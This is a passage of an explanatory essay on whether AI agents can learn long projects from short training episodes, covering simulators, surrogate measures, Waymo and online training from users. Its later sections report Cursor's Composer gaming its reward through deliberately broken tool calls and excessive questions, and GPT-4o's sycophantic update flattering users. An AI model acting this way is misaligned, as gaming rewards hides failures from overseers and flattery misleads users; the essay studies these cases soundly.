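Another approach builds long tasks out of short ones. *h1* (2025) joined short school maths problems into chains and trained a small model on progressively longer chains, so the later training episodes were no longer short. The model improved on the chains and on harder problems, including some from mathematics competitions. Success on the chains depended on more than accuracy on single problems, so the model also had to learn to carry results from one problem to the next.

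Nie, Lan and colleagues tested what happens without the longer episodes. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (October 2026), models had to process tables of numbers in a fixed series of operations, such as sorting rows and removing columns. At each step, the model saw all the tables made so far and chose between two possible next operations. The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on correct examples from four-step jobs, then tested it on longer ones:

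| Training | 4-step jobs | 8-step jobs | 16-step jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these jobs | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 4-step jobs only | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Jobs of the same length as the test | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

DeepMind's AdA kept improving for about twice as long as its longest training episodes, but this model mostly failed at twice the length. Its earlier mistakes were only part of the problem. When the researchers restored the correct state before every decision in the 16-step jobs, the model still chose correctly only 50.4% of the time after the fourth step, about the same as tossing a coin.

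The model still had the skill, however. When the researchers hid the contents of every table except those needed for the correct next operation, it completed 18 of 20 jobs. This revealed part of the answer, because choosing what to hide required knowing the correct operation. With a simpler rule that showed only the two newest tables, the model completed 4 jobs in one set of 20 and none in another. This model couldn't work out for itself what mattered, but an agent that could might get much further on short training.

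Larger models may have less trouble. A model with 27 billion weights completed 16 of 20 long jobs without training on such work, although Nie and colleagues did not test whether training it on short jobs would carry over to long ones. After they trained it on short experiments in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, it completed 26 of 30 short test runs and 5 of 30 long ones, but the long experiments also involved different kinds of task.

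Adding longer experiments to the training made the model choose the expected next action more often (82% of the time instead of 70%) but complete fewer experiments (27 of 90 runs instead of 46). *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that longer attempts helped agents learn tasks involving several apps, but hurt learning and made training unstable on a different set of tasks. Longer training episodes therefore don't guarantee skill at longer work, even where short ones are clearly not enough.

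### How many rounds of trying are needed?

Once the recordings exist, joining fragments requires only computation. A learner that must gather its own experience faces a further limit, because it may not know what to try next until it sees how the last attempt turned out.

Mathematicians study a simple version of this called the multi-armed bandit. Suppose a company has several possible offers, doesn't know which is best, and has a million customers to try them on. Its regret is how much less it earns than if it had made everyone the best offer. If it sees each customer's response before approaching the next, it can adjust after each one. In the batched version, it must choose the offers for a whole group before seeing any of that group's responses.

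Surprisingly few groups are enough. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method whose guaranteed regret, apart from a constant, is at most T^(1/B) times that of the best one-at-a-time method, where T is the number of trials and B the number of rounds. For a million trials, the factor is:

| Rounds | Factor |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 |

Increasing the number of rounds beyond a multiple of log T therefore improves the result by no more than a constant factor. Fully matching the one-at-a-time method takes at least on the order of log T / log log T rounds. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) shows that under a less demanding standard, based only on the worst possible gap between the offers, a number of rounds proportional to log log T comes close to the best possible result. With natural logarithms, log log T is about 2.6 for a million trials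 and 3.0 for a billion. Medical trials are often limited to very few rounds, which is one reason *Batched bandit problems* (2015) studied the question.

This means parallel copies can replace most of the back-and-forth with wide trials. But bandit problems have no stages. Each offer's average result stays the same, and today's choice doesn't affect which choices are available tomorrow. In a long project, some choices appear only after earlier ones have gone well.

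Suppose a project has 100 stages, each with ten possible moves. Only one move at each stage is right, and a wrong one ends the attempt. A million copies can try every combination for the first six stages, so one of them gets through. The next million repeat those six moves and try every combination for the following six. Finishing the project takes about 17 rounds. A billion copies can cover nine stages per round and finish in about 12 rounds, so a thousand times as many copies saves only five rounds.

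In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove limits of this kind for a broader class of tasks, which have a fixed number of steps and whose rewards and changes of situation follow linear formulas. They count how often a developer must deploy a new policy, assuming that each policy can gather a large batch of data before the next replaces it. They also give algorithms that need the fewest possible deployments in that setting.

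Far fewer rounds are needed if copies can start at any stage. If each of the 100 stages has a saved starting point, 1,000 copies can try all ten moves at every stage in a single round. Prior knowledge also helps. If a language model can rule out eight of the ten moves at each stage in advance, a million copies can cover 19 stages per round and finish in about six rounds.

### Rounds multiplied by delay

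If each round has to wait for the outcome of the one before, then

minimum time = number of rounds × delay before the outcome

Ten rounds with a one-year outcome take ten years, however many instances run. For the 100-stage project, the times would be:

| Arrangement | Rounds | If results take a day | If results take a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million copies, ten possible moves | 17 | 17 days | 17 years |
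| A billion copies, ten possible moves | 12 | 12 days | 12 years |
| A million copies, two plausible moves | 6 | 6 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 copies, a saved start at every stage | 1 | 1 day | 1 year |

These are minimum times for copies that divide the work perfectly. Current training methods, such as the one used to train OpenAI's Rerun, use far more rounds.

Starting new rounds more often doesn't remove the wait for results. If a company launched a new group of projects every month instead of every year, February's group would have to choose what to try before January's results were in. It could widen the search by trying something different from January's group, but it couldn't build on what that group found.

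The delay would shrink if some early sign reliably predicted the outcome. Old records can also replace some rounds, because the waiting is already over. A bank with 30 years of loan records knows which borrowers repaid, and a model can learn from all of them in a day. But the records cover only the loans the bank chose to make. If the model proposes a new kind of 20-year loan, the bank may have to wait up to 20 years to see whether borrowers repay it.

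## Can long experience be simulated?

A bank has no records of how borrowers would repay a loan it has never offered. But it could build a model of its borrowers and simulate 20 years of repayments in an afternoon. If the model were accurate, the bank would not have to wait 20 years to find out.

Simulation could therefore remove the trade-off between long episodes and many episodes. A simulator that runs a year in an hour, 8,760 times faster than reality, would give 10,000 copies a total of 10,000 years of experience in that hour. Each copy would reach its sixth month and face the results of what it did in its fourth. A million copies would finish the 100-stage project in 17 hours, instead of the 17 years they need when results take a year.

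This works only if the simulator runs faster than reality and its errors don't grow so large that the AI learns the wrong lessons from the later simulated months.

### Speed

Running more copies of a simulator doesn't make each one faster. OpenAI's training games of *Dota 2* ran at half speed, however many ran at once. That is fine for a 45-minute game, but a one-year project simulated at half speed would take two years.

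A program that models a shop's accounts can simulate a year in seconds, because it has nothing to calculate between one sale and the next. Simulating everything an agent sees takes much longer. One of the faster visual simulators of 2025 produces 21 images a second on a single chip, for a video game that runs at 20 images a second, so simulating a year of the game takes 348 days.

Office work done in text is easier to speed up. A simulated client can answer an email in seconds, while a real one might take days. But the simulator can't shorten the time the agent needs to do its own work.

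### How small errors grow

Suppose a simulated shop gains customers slightly too easily, which inflates its customer count by a further 1% each week. With an error of e per step, the total error after n steps is (1 + e)ⁿ − 1.

| Error per week | After 4 weeks | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 30% | 68% | 177 times too many customers |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% | 5% | 68% |

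A simulator that is ten times as accurate as another can run about ten times as long before its errors grow as large. A month of training in the less accurate one would teach an agent roughly the right lessons, but ten years would teach it to run a kind of business that could not exist.

Not all errors grow like this. If the simulator is randomly 1% too high or 1% too low each week, the typical error after a year is only about 7%. Some systems also have limits that cap the error. For example, a restaurant with 40 tables can't fill more than 40, however wrong the simulated demand is.

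However, training can magnify a small fault in the simulator, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well there. If simulated customers don't mind midnight phone calls, the agent will learn to make them.

### What can be simulated well

| Domain | What the simulator has to reproduce | How well this works |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based games | The rules | Exactly |
| Software | The code, and the people who use and maintain it | Exactly for the code, roughly for the people |
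| Robot movement | Objects, friction and contact | Well enough for some skills to carry over |
| Driving | Roads, sensors and other road users | Well for many short scenes, less well for people directing traffic |
| Individual people | What someone will decide after all that has happened | Plausibly within a conversation, but with too much cooperation |
| Markets | What many people will want, and how rivals will react | Only from past behaviour or by assumption |

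*Dota 2* and *StarCraft II* can be simulated exactly because an AI can train in the games themselves, where winning in training is the same as winning the real game. Software comes close because a developer can run the actual program, but the program also has to satisfy people. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which AI models fix real software bugs.

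Robots have to deal with physical objects, which no simulator reproduces perfectly. In its early years, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the hand could then solve a real one, though with significant caveats. The journalist Timothy B. Lee discusses the case in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He accepts that a simulator only has to be good enough for the skill to carry over, but he thinks meeting that standard becomes exponentially harder as tasks get more complex.

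### Simulators learned from video

When nobody can write down an environment's rules, developers can train a neural network, called a world model, on recordings to predict what happens next. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained one on 2,541 hours of people playing *Minecraft*, a game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools. The model generates the next image from the recent images and the player's next action. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from the same recordings and then practised inside the world model, without playing the real game during training.

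Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 one-hour test episodes of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found a diamond in only 0.7%. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to get a diamond. Still, no earlier agent had found one without practising in the real game. Practice inside the world model helped most with the hardest steps.

Hafner and colleagues had the network predict each clean image directly, because an earlier method left small flaws that accumulated from one image to the next. They also slightly corrupted the past images the model works from, which makes it less sensitive to flaws in its own output. They report that image quality no longer declines, however long the run.

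However, the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of the simulated world's history, and the items a player is carrying sometimes change for no reason. For simulating long experience, this short memory is a worse fault than a blurred picture. In a simulated company with the same weakness, a promise would have no effect a minute later.

Dreamer 4 also didn't learn the whole route to a diamond by itself. Its value function accounted for rewards beyond the end of each imagined stretch, but its discount factor of 0.997 at 20 steps a second gives a planning horizon of only about 17 seconds. The researchers had divided the route into smaller tasks, and a fixed sequence of prompts told the agent which one to do next. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn real skills in a learned simulator, but not that it can learn a long plan there.

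### Waymo's record

Lee's main example is Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company. By 2021, its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. Even so, Lee wrote, it did not seem superhuman. Its cars crashed much less often than the average driver, but they had trouble handling unusual traffic and following directions from police officers, and they did not yet carry passengers on freeways without a human driver. He argued that to simulate an officer directing traffic, a developer would have to simulate the officer's brain as well as his body.

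The case for calling Waymo superhuman on safety has become much stronger. Waymo reports that across 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. These are the company's own figures, and the cars in an earlier version of the data drove only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). But the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found from federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

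Lee's specific examples have held up better. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo began service on California freeways in November 2025, paused it in May 2026 because of trouble with construction sites, and resumed in July. On 11 November 2026, the state barred its cars from freeways after three drove into a closed construction zone and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic.

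Waymo has also recalled its software over how it responds to officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed.

The construction zone incidents support Lee's broader point that a simulator can leave out what its builders haven't understood, though they fit his explanation less well, because simulating a row of cones doesn't require simulating a brain. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls simulation essential for both training and testing,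 so those corrections had presumably worked in simulation.

Waymo's newer simulator draws on much more than the company's own driving. Waymo (2026) built it on Genie 3, a DeepMind world model trained on a huge, varied set of videos, so it can generate scenes the cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can also replay a real drive to see what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Because much of the training data can come from existing video, the simulator weakens Lee's claim that developers must first collect the data by slow, laborious methods. Hafner and colleagues found something similar in *Minecraft*, where their model needed records of the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of gameplay to learn most of what actions do.

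But tornadoes and elephants are rare events, like the database failure that a million one-hour instances would soon encounter. They don't take months to develop. Waymo's example of a long scene is two cars negotiating a narrow lane, and the company says longer simulations are harder to compute and keep stable. Waymo's success shows that simulation can supply a great variety of short experience, which is most of what a driver needs.

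### Simulated people

Long projects and relationships mostly depend on other people, and developers already use language models to simulate those people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how realistic these simulations are. They had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with the same AI agent serving them. On a 0-to-100 realism index, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

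The simulated customers were too easy to serve. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulators. Real customers often wrote very short messages and complained when things went wrong, while the simulators tended to be polite and give all the details at once. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic as customers.

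People in that study were playing a part, so they had no reason to lose interest in the flight they had been told to book. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model everything said so far and asked it for the customer's next message. A second model then rated both the real and the simulated message from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

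The simulator was close to reality for customers who later bought, with an average error of 0.09. For those who didn't buy, it was 0.40 too high. These customers resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. When Chen told the simulator that it could be bored or impatient, its replies became less keen on average, but mostly in the wrong conversations.

This makes sales pressure look more effective than it is. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers kept considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. An agent trained on the simulated customers would learn to pitch too often.

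Chen's test also can't measure how far a simulator drifts over a conversation, because every simulated message followed a real history. A rough estimate of how much the error might grow assumes that each message is independent. A real non-buyer would then get through ten messages without resisting about 6% of the time, and a simulated one about 23%. After 20 messages, the simulated non-buyer would be about 18 times as likely as the real one to have shown no resistance.

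*SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for people in evaluating AI assistants over several turns, when the simulators have profiles to work from. But a simulator that is good enough to compare two assistants can still work poorly for training, because the agent will learn to exploit the simulator's errors. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) distinguishes between how often simulated users object overall and whether they object more when the assistant behaves worse. If a simulator matches real users only in the overall rate, an agent trained on it would never learn which of its actions cause objections.

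Developers with enough users can avoid these problems by training on real users, as Cursor does, but then they again have to wait for real time to pass.

### Facts that nobody has yet

Even a perfect model of how people think would need information about the situation they are in. Lee imagines China training an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan. The AI would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, whether Taiwan has secret weapons and how the American public would react. It could not work these out from first principles, and China can't hold practice invasions to find out.

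Reed makes a stronger argument about markets. He suspects that much of what people want from a new product isn't a fact until they choose whether to buy it, whereas Taiwan's troops have a location even if China doesn't know it. He calls this "basically a Hayekian point", after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge that no single planner could collect. If Reed is right, even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not generate the data.

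A simulated market can only work out the consequences of what its builders assumed. If they assume that 5% of visitors will buy a new product, and the true share is 2%, the simulation will still show 5% after a million simulated years. Waymo can compare its simulator with millions of real miles a week, but a company with an unreleased product has nothing to compare its simulated customers with.

Reed's argument is too strong for ordinary purchases, though. A supermarket can predict next week's milk sales quite well from last year's, even if its customers haven't decided what to buy. The argument works best for new products and for situations that AI creates, such as how people will bargain once most sellers are AI agents.

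### Good enough to learn from

A simulator could train an agent to find out what share of visitors buy, so the simulator itself may not have to get the 2% right. The developer would build thousands of simulated markets in which that share ranges from 0.1% to 20%, with rivals that react quickly in some and slowly in others. No fixed strategy would work in all of them, so the agent would do best by first testing which kind of market it was in. In the real market, the agent could easily tell a 2% share from a 5% share after 1,000 visitors, because the first would produce about 20 sales and the second about 50.

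This is the third position described earlier, with simulation supplying the training tasks. DeepMind's AdA learned to discover hidden rules in much this way, although DeepMind tested it only in the kind of simulated world it had trained in. Reed doubts that a data centre could produce a perfect method of continual learning, but that matters less here because an agent with a far from perfect method could still be useful or dangerous.

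The approach works best when the developer knows what is uncertain and can vary it. In Lee's example, if nobody has realised that fuel sloshing around in a tank can push a rocket off course, that effect will be missing from every version of the simulator. An agent might still notice that something was wrong, but only after losing a rocket in the first real launch.

Once the agent leaves the simulator, it also can learn only as fast as real outcomes arrive. It can measure sales within days, but if the way it sells makes customers leave after a year, it will have to wait a year to find out, unless something they do in the first week predicts that they will leave.

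## Do quick signals predict later consequences?

A customer who will cancel next year may already be logging in less often this week. A company that knows how strongly login frequency is linked to cancellation can judge a new sales method within days instead of waiting a year to count the cancellations.

A surrogate is an early measure that people use to predict a much later outcome. Doctors testing a cancer drug often look at tumour size before they know how long patients will live, and a school system may judge smaller classes by test scores because the pupils' earnings are decades away. If surrogates predict later outcomes well, short AI episodes can teach much more than their length suggests. With a signal that arrives in a week instead of a year, ten rounds of learning would take ten weeks instead of ten years.

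### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early measures into one forecast of a later outcome. The method uses two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records which participants received a treatment, such as a training course, and everyone's early results. The other is a historical record of people's early results and final outcomes, and it doesn't need to show who was treated.

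The surrogate index is the final outcome to expect for somebody with given early results, according to the historical record:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the final outcome, S stands for the early measures and X for facts from before the treatment, such as age. Researchers calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. Their forecast of the long-run effect is the average index of the treated people minus the average index of the untreated ones. With a single early measure and a straight-line relationship, this becomes

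forecast effect = γ × (S̄₁ − S̄₀)

where S̄₁ and S̄₀ are the early averages of the treated and untreated groups, and γ is how much the final outcome rises with each extra point. The index does much the same job as the value function in OpenAI Five's training.

Suppose that in a chatbot company's past data, each extra point of user satisfaction in the first week goes with two extra points of retention, the percentage of users still using the chatbot a year later. The company tests an update that makes the chatbot flatter users, and satisfaction rises by one point. The company therefore forecasts a retention change of 2 × 1 = +2 points. But users gradually notice that the chatbot praises everything, which lowers their trust by five points, and each lost point of trust reduces retention by one point. The true change in retention is 2 × 1 − 5 = −3 points.

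| Update | Satisfaction | Trust | Forecast from satisfaction | True effect on retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | +1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Slight flattery | +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Heavy flattery | +1 | −5 | +2 | −3 |

Testing the update on a million more users would only make the company more confident of the +2. The forecast has the wrong sign only in the last row, where the hidden loss is larger than the visible gain.

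Athey and colleagues rule out such hidden effects by assumption. Their surrogacy condition requires the treatment's whole effect on the final outcome to run through the early measures. In symbols,

W ⊥ Y | S, X

where W records whether a person received the treatment. Once S and X are known, W must provide no further information about Y. Joining fragments of experience into a longer plan depends on a similar condition.

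Measuring more things early makes the condition easier to meet. If the chatbot company also asked about trust in the first week and found the five-point drop, its forecast would be 2 × 1 + 1 × (−5) = −3, which is correct. Athey and colleagues give the example of online ads. People who click on an informative ad often buy the product, but a clickbait ad attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring how long people spend on the seller's website would probably make the forecast of purchases more accurate. However, a first-week survey can't detect a loss of trust if users don't notice the flattery until the third month.

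The historical link between early and final results must also hold for the people in the experiment, a condition that Athey and colleagues call comparability. The link can mislead even among the people it came from. For example, people with a lot of free time may use a chatbot more this week and also be more likely to use it next year. If half of the two-point link came from such differences, raising satisfaction by one point would raise retention by only one point. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that forecasts that ignore these influences overestimate long-run effects. A company may then see engagement rise and approve a change that drives users away, a failure that statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases where such influences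 are unmeasured.

The company can't discover any of this from the two data sets alone. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions have no testable implications in such data. Somebody has to follow at least some people from the treatment to the final outcome.

### A test with nine years of data

Athey and colleagues had such data for GAIN, a program that helped Californians on welfare find work. In the late 1980s, a randomised trial in Riverside County offered it to 4,405 people and withheld it from 1,040 others. Over the next nine years, the program raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

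The team set aside Riverside's later results and tried to forecast them from the results of its first few quarters. They estimated the link between early and later results using data from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them had been in the program.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect on employment so far | Forecast of the nine-year average |
|---|---|---|
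| 1 | +4.9 points | +1.1 points |
| 2 | +8.7 | +3.3 |
| 4 | +11.0 | +4.7 |
| 6 | +11.7 | +6.1 |
| 12 | +10.8 | +6.5 |
| 24 | +8.5 | +6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the forecast was only 0.3 points too low, and it would have been available seven and a half years early. An estimate that assumed the early gain would last would have been almost twice the real effect. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, so employment rose fast and the gain later shrank. The index allowed for this because it was based on how employment had changed over time in the other counties. Its earnings forecast was also close, at $239 a quarter compared with a measured $249.

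The test was easier than it looks, though, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters. They account for about 2 of the 6.4 points (11.7 × 6/36), so the team had to forecast only the rest. The forecast after one quarter was also poor, at less than a fifth of the true effect. That quarter's results alone would not have shown that five more were needed, and the team could tell that six were enough only because the nine years had already passed.

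They also used the full data to check their assumptions. With one quarter of early results, people in the program did 5.2 points better in the long run than those results could explain. With six quarters, the unexplained difference was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The comparability assumption failed, because people in Riverside did about one point worse than people elsewhere with the same early record. This probably did little harm, since a shift that affects treated and untreated people equally cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

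Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data would be compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so most of the forecast's precision comes from the assumption. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a public library of indices that have matched long-run results, so that the next job program could use one of them.

### How Google measured blindness to ads

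A job program takes years to set up and follow, but a large website can run many experiments at once. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes experiments Google ran this way to learn how the ads people see on its search page change their willingness to click on later ones. Google calls a learned tendency to ignore ads "blindness" and the opposite "sightedness".

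The usual method is an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives some users version A of a page and others version B, then compares the results. If version B shows more ads, it gets more clicks at once, but over the following months its users may also learn to ignore ads. The measured difference combines the two effects. The immediate effect also changes with the season and with other updates to the page, often by more than the learned effect researchers want to measure. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for these changes with statistical models.

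After running versions A and B for several months, they showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had experienced before. Suppose people who had seen version B now click on 4.8 ads per hundred searches, while people who had seen version A click on 5.0. The 4% gap measures learned blindness.

This measurement is available only after the experiment ends. To track the learning during the experiment, the researchers also showed version B to a second group, newly chosen each day from people who normally saw A. Each day, some people had been seeing B for months and others were seeing it for the first time. The difference between the two groups showed what people had learned from long exposure to B.

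The researchers followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, roughly along the curve

L(t) = L∞ × (1 − e^(−kt))

where L(t) is the learned change after time t, L∞ is its final size and k is the learning rate. The same k fitted all ten changes reasonably well, and a shared rate makes early measurements more useful. If half of the change always came in the first month, a 2% drop after one month would point to a final drop of 4%.

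Hohnhold and colleagues then built a model that predicts the learned change from short-term measures. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that ad blindness depends on the quality of the ads people have seen or clicked on, measured by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to. Each example for the model was a study that usually lasted about three months, so the team had to work with "extremely small data at Google". They chose simple, interpretable models, partly because a complicated one could fit so few examples by chance.

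Google used these results to halve the number of ads on its mobile search page over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and the business, although short A/B tests might have favoured showing more ads. They had also changed how Google ranks ads to give more weight to whether people are satisfied after clicking.

The study is good evidence that many short tests can replace long ones once some long observations exist. Google used a small number of three-month studies to establish how ad quality affects later clicking, and could then judge many similar changes from short tests. The model worked for changes to the ads, but the researchers found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict. The model also forecast average behaviour across millions of people, so a company couldn't rely on such a forecast to know whether one particular client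 would stay.

### How often early results mislead

Microsoft, Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook and Google each run more than 10,000 online experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) brought together 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities to discuss what can be learned from such short tests about long-term effects.

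The experts mostly agreed that an effect rarely changes sign over time. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts also thought that published work exaggerates the problem, because reversals make better stories.

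The size of an effect changes much more often. Adding badges to Pinterest raised daily use by 7% at first, but the long-run gain was 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads were sometimes more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Where reversals did occur, they often involved the quality of what people were seeing:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
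|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time on the site at first | More time after a year |
| Facebook removed quality measures from one group's ranking | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |

Microsoft deliberately gave some users of its search engine, Bing, worse results. These users had to work harder to find what they wanted, and they gradually came back less often. A company that counted only searches could have mistaken the extra searches for greater interest.

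Sigerson and colleagues say reversals are also more common in pricing and in games that charge players so heavily that they leave. All these cases resemble the flattering chatbot, because the change affects both people's immediate response and their slower judgement of whether the product is worth using.

Even an early signal that usually agrees with later outcomes can therefore mislead training. Suppose a developer has 200 possible updates, and the signal correctly predicts whether the long-term effect is good or bad for 190 of them. If the other ten are flattering updates with the highest satisfaction scores, and the developer launches the ten top-scoring updates, all ten will have bad long-term effects. As with a faulty simulator, training for high scores can favor the cases where the signal is wrong.

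One participant described how people can do the same. A company might find that users who are active after seven days are usually still active after sixty, then send everyone a notification on day seven. More users would be active that day, but their activity would no longer predict much about day sixty. Sigerson and colleagues report that surrogates generally work only among experiments of the same kind and can go out of date as those experiments change.

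A complicated index isn't always better than a simple one. The experts found it hard to beat the early value of the outcome itself, such as forecasting use in six months from this week's use. But early values work less well for new products, radical changes and rare events such as booking a holiday. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, in a setting where early revenue was a poor guide, choosing whom to target by their revenue in the first one to six months was not detectably better than existing practice. But after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

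Sigerson and colleagues prefer to learn the link between early and late results from past experiments, because differences between people can't distort it in the same way. This requires at least as many relevant long experiments as there are early measures in the index, and few platforms have many. The existing experiments are also a biased sample, because teams usually stop tests early when the effect is very good or very bad. The experts concluded that checking a surrogate requires running some long experiments.

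### Cursor's models learn from live users

The experiments at Google and Facebook helped people decide which changes to make, whereas Cursor uses its customers' reactions to adjust its models' weights directly.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, use a simplified version to explain the reward for Cursor Tab, the company's edit-suggestion model. The model earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

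0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by suggesting an edit only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. By the company's own figures, the trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers probably accepted about as many edits as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) while seeing far fewer that they didn't want.

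Tab hardly needs a surrogate, because it predicts the programmer's next edit and the programmer's response shows within seconds whether the prediction was right. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a harder job because it reads files, runs commands and changes code across a project, and a change that looks fine today may cause problems months later.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on real work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version. If it passes, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor already trained Composer in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues found the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it.

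In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and Composer responded 10.3% faster. These improvements are modest, and the company that sells the product reported them. An edit that stays in the code is a better sign than one a user merely accepts, because people have had time to find out whether it works. However, Jackson and colleagues don't say how long an edit had to stay in the code to count.

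Composer also learned to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, such as with a badly formed command. Composer learned to make these broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad results.

Composer then learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit loses 1, and Composer has a 40% chance of getting a particular edit right. Making the edit has an expected reward of −0.2, while asking what the user meant earns 0. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking them, and it would have made fewer and fewer edits if Cursor hadn't noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward.

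Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real. A simulated test gives a cheating model a higher score, while people trying to finish their work complain. This argument is convincing for faults that users notice quickly. But most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour, and a user may be happy with code that another programmer can barely understand a year later. The two tricks that Cursor caught both had visible effects soon after they began, so they are weak evidence of how often tricks with slower effects go undetected.

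Cursor expects its agents to work longer in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often, and it is adapting its training to this. Users will give less feedback, but they will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. If a user takes a day to respond, however, Cursor can complete at most one full round of feedback and training a day, compared with almost five now.

Cursor is also looking at training Composer for particular organisations. This could teach the model behaviour that matters in one workplace, but each organisation would provide far less data than all of Cursor's users combined.

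### The GPT-4o update

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows what can go wrong when a company relies on quick reactions. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. As well as flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

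OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. These ratings are often helpful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

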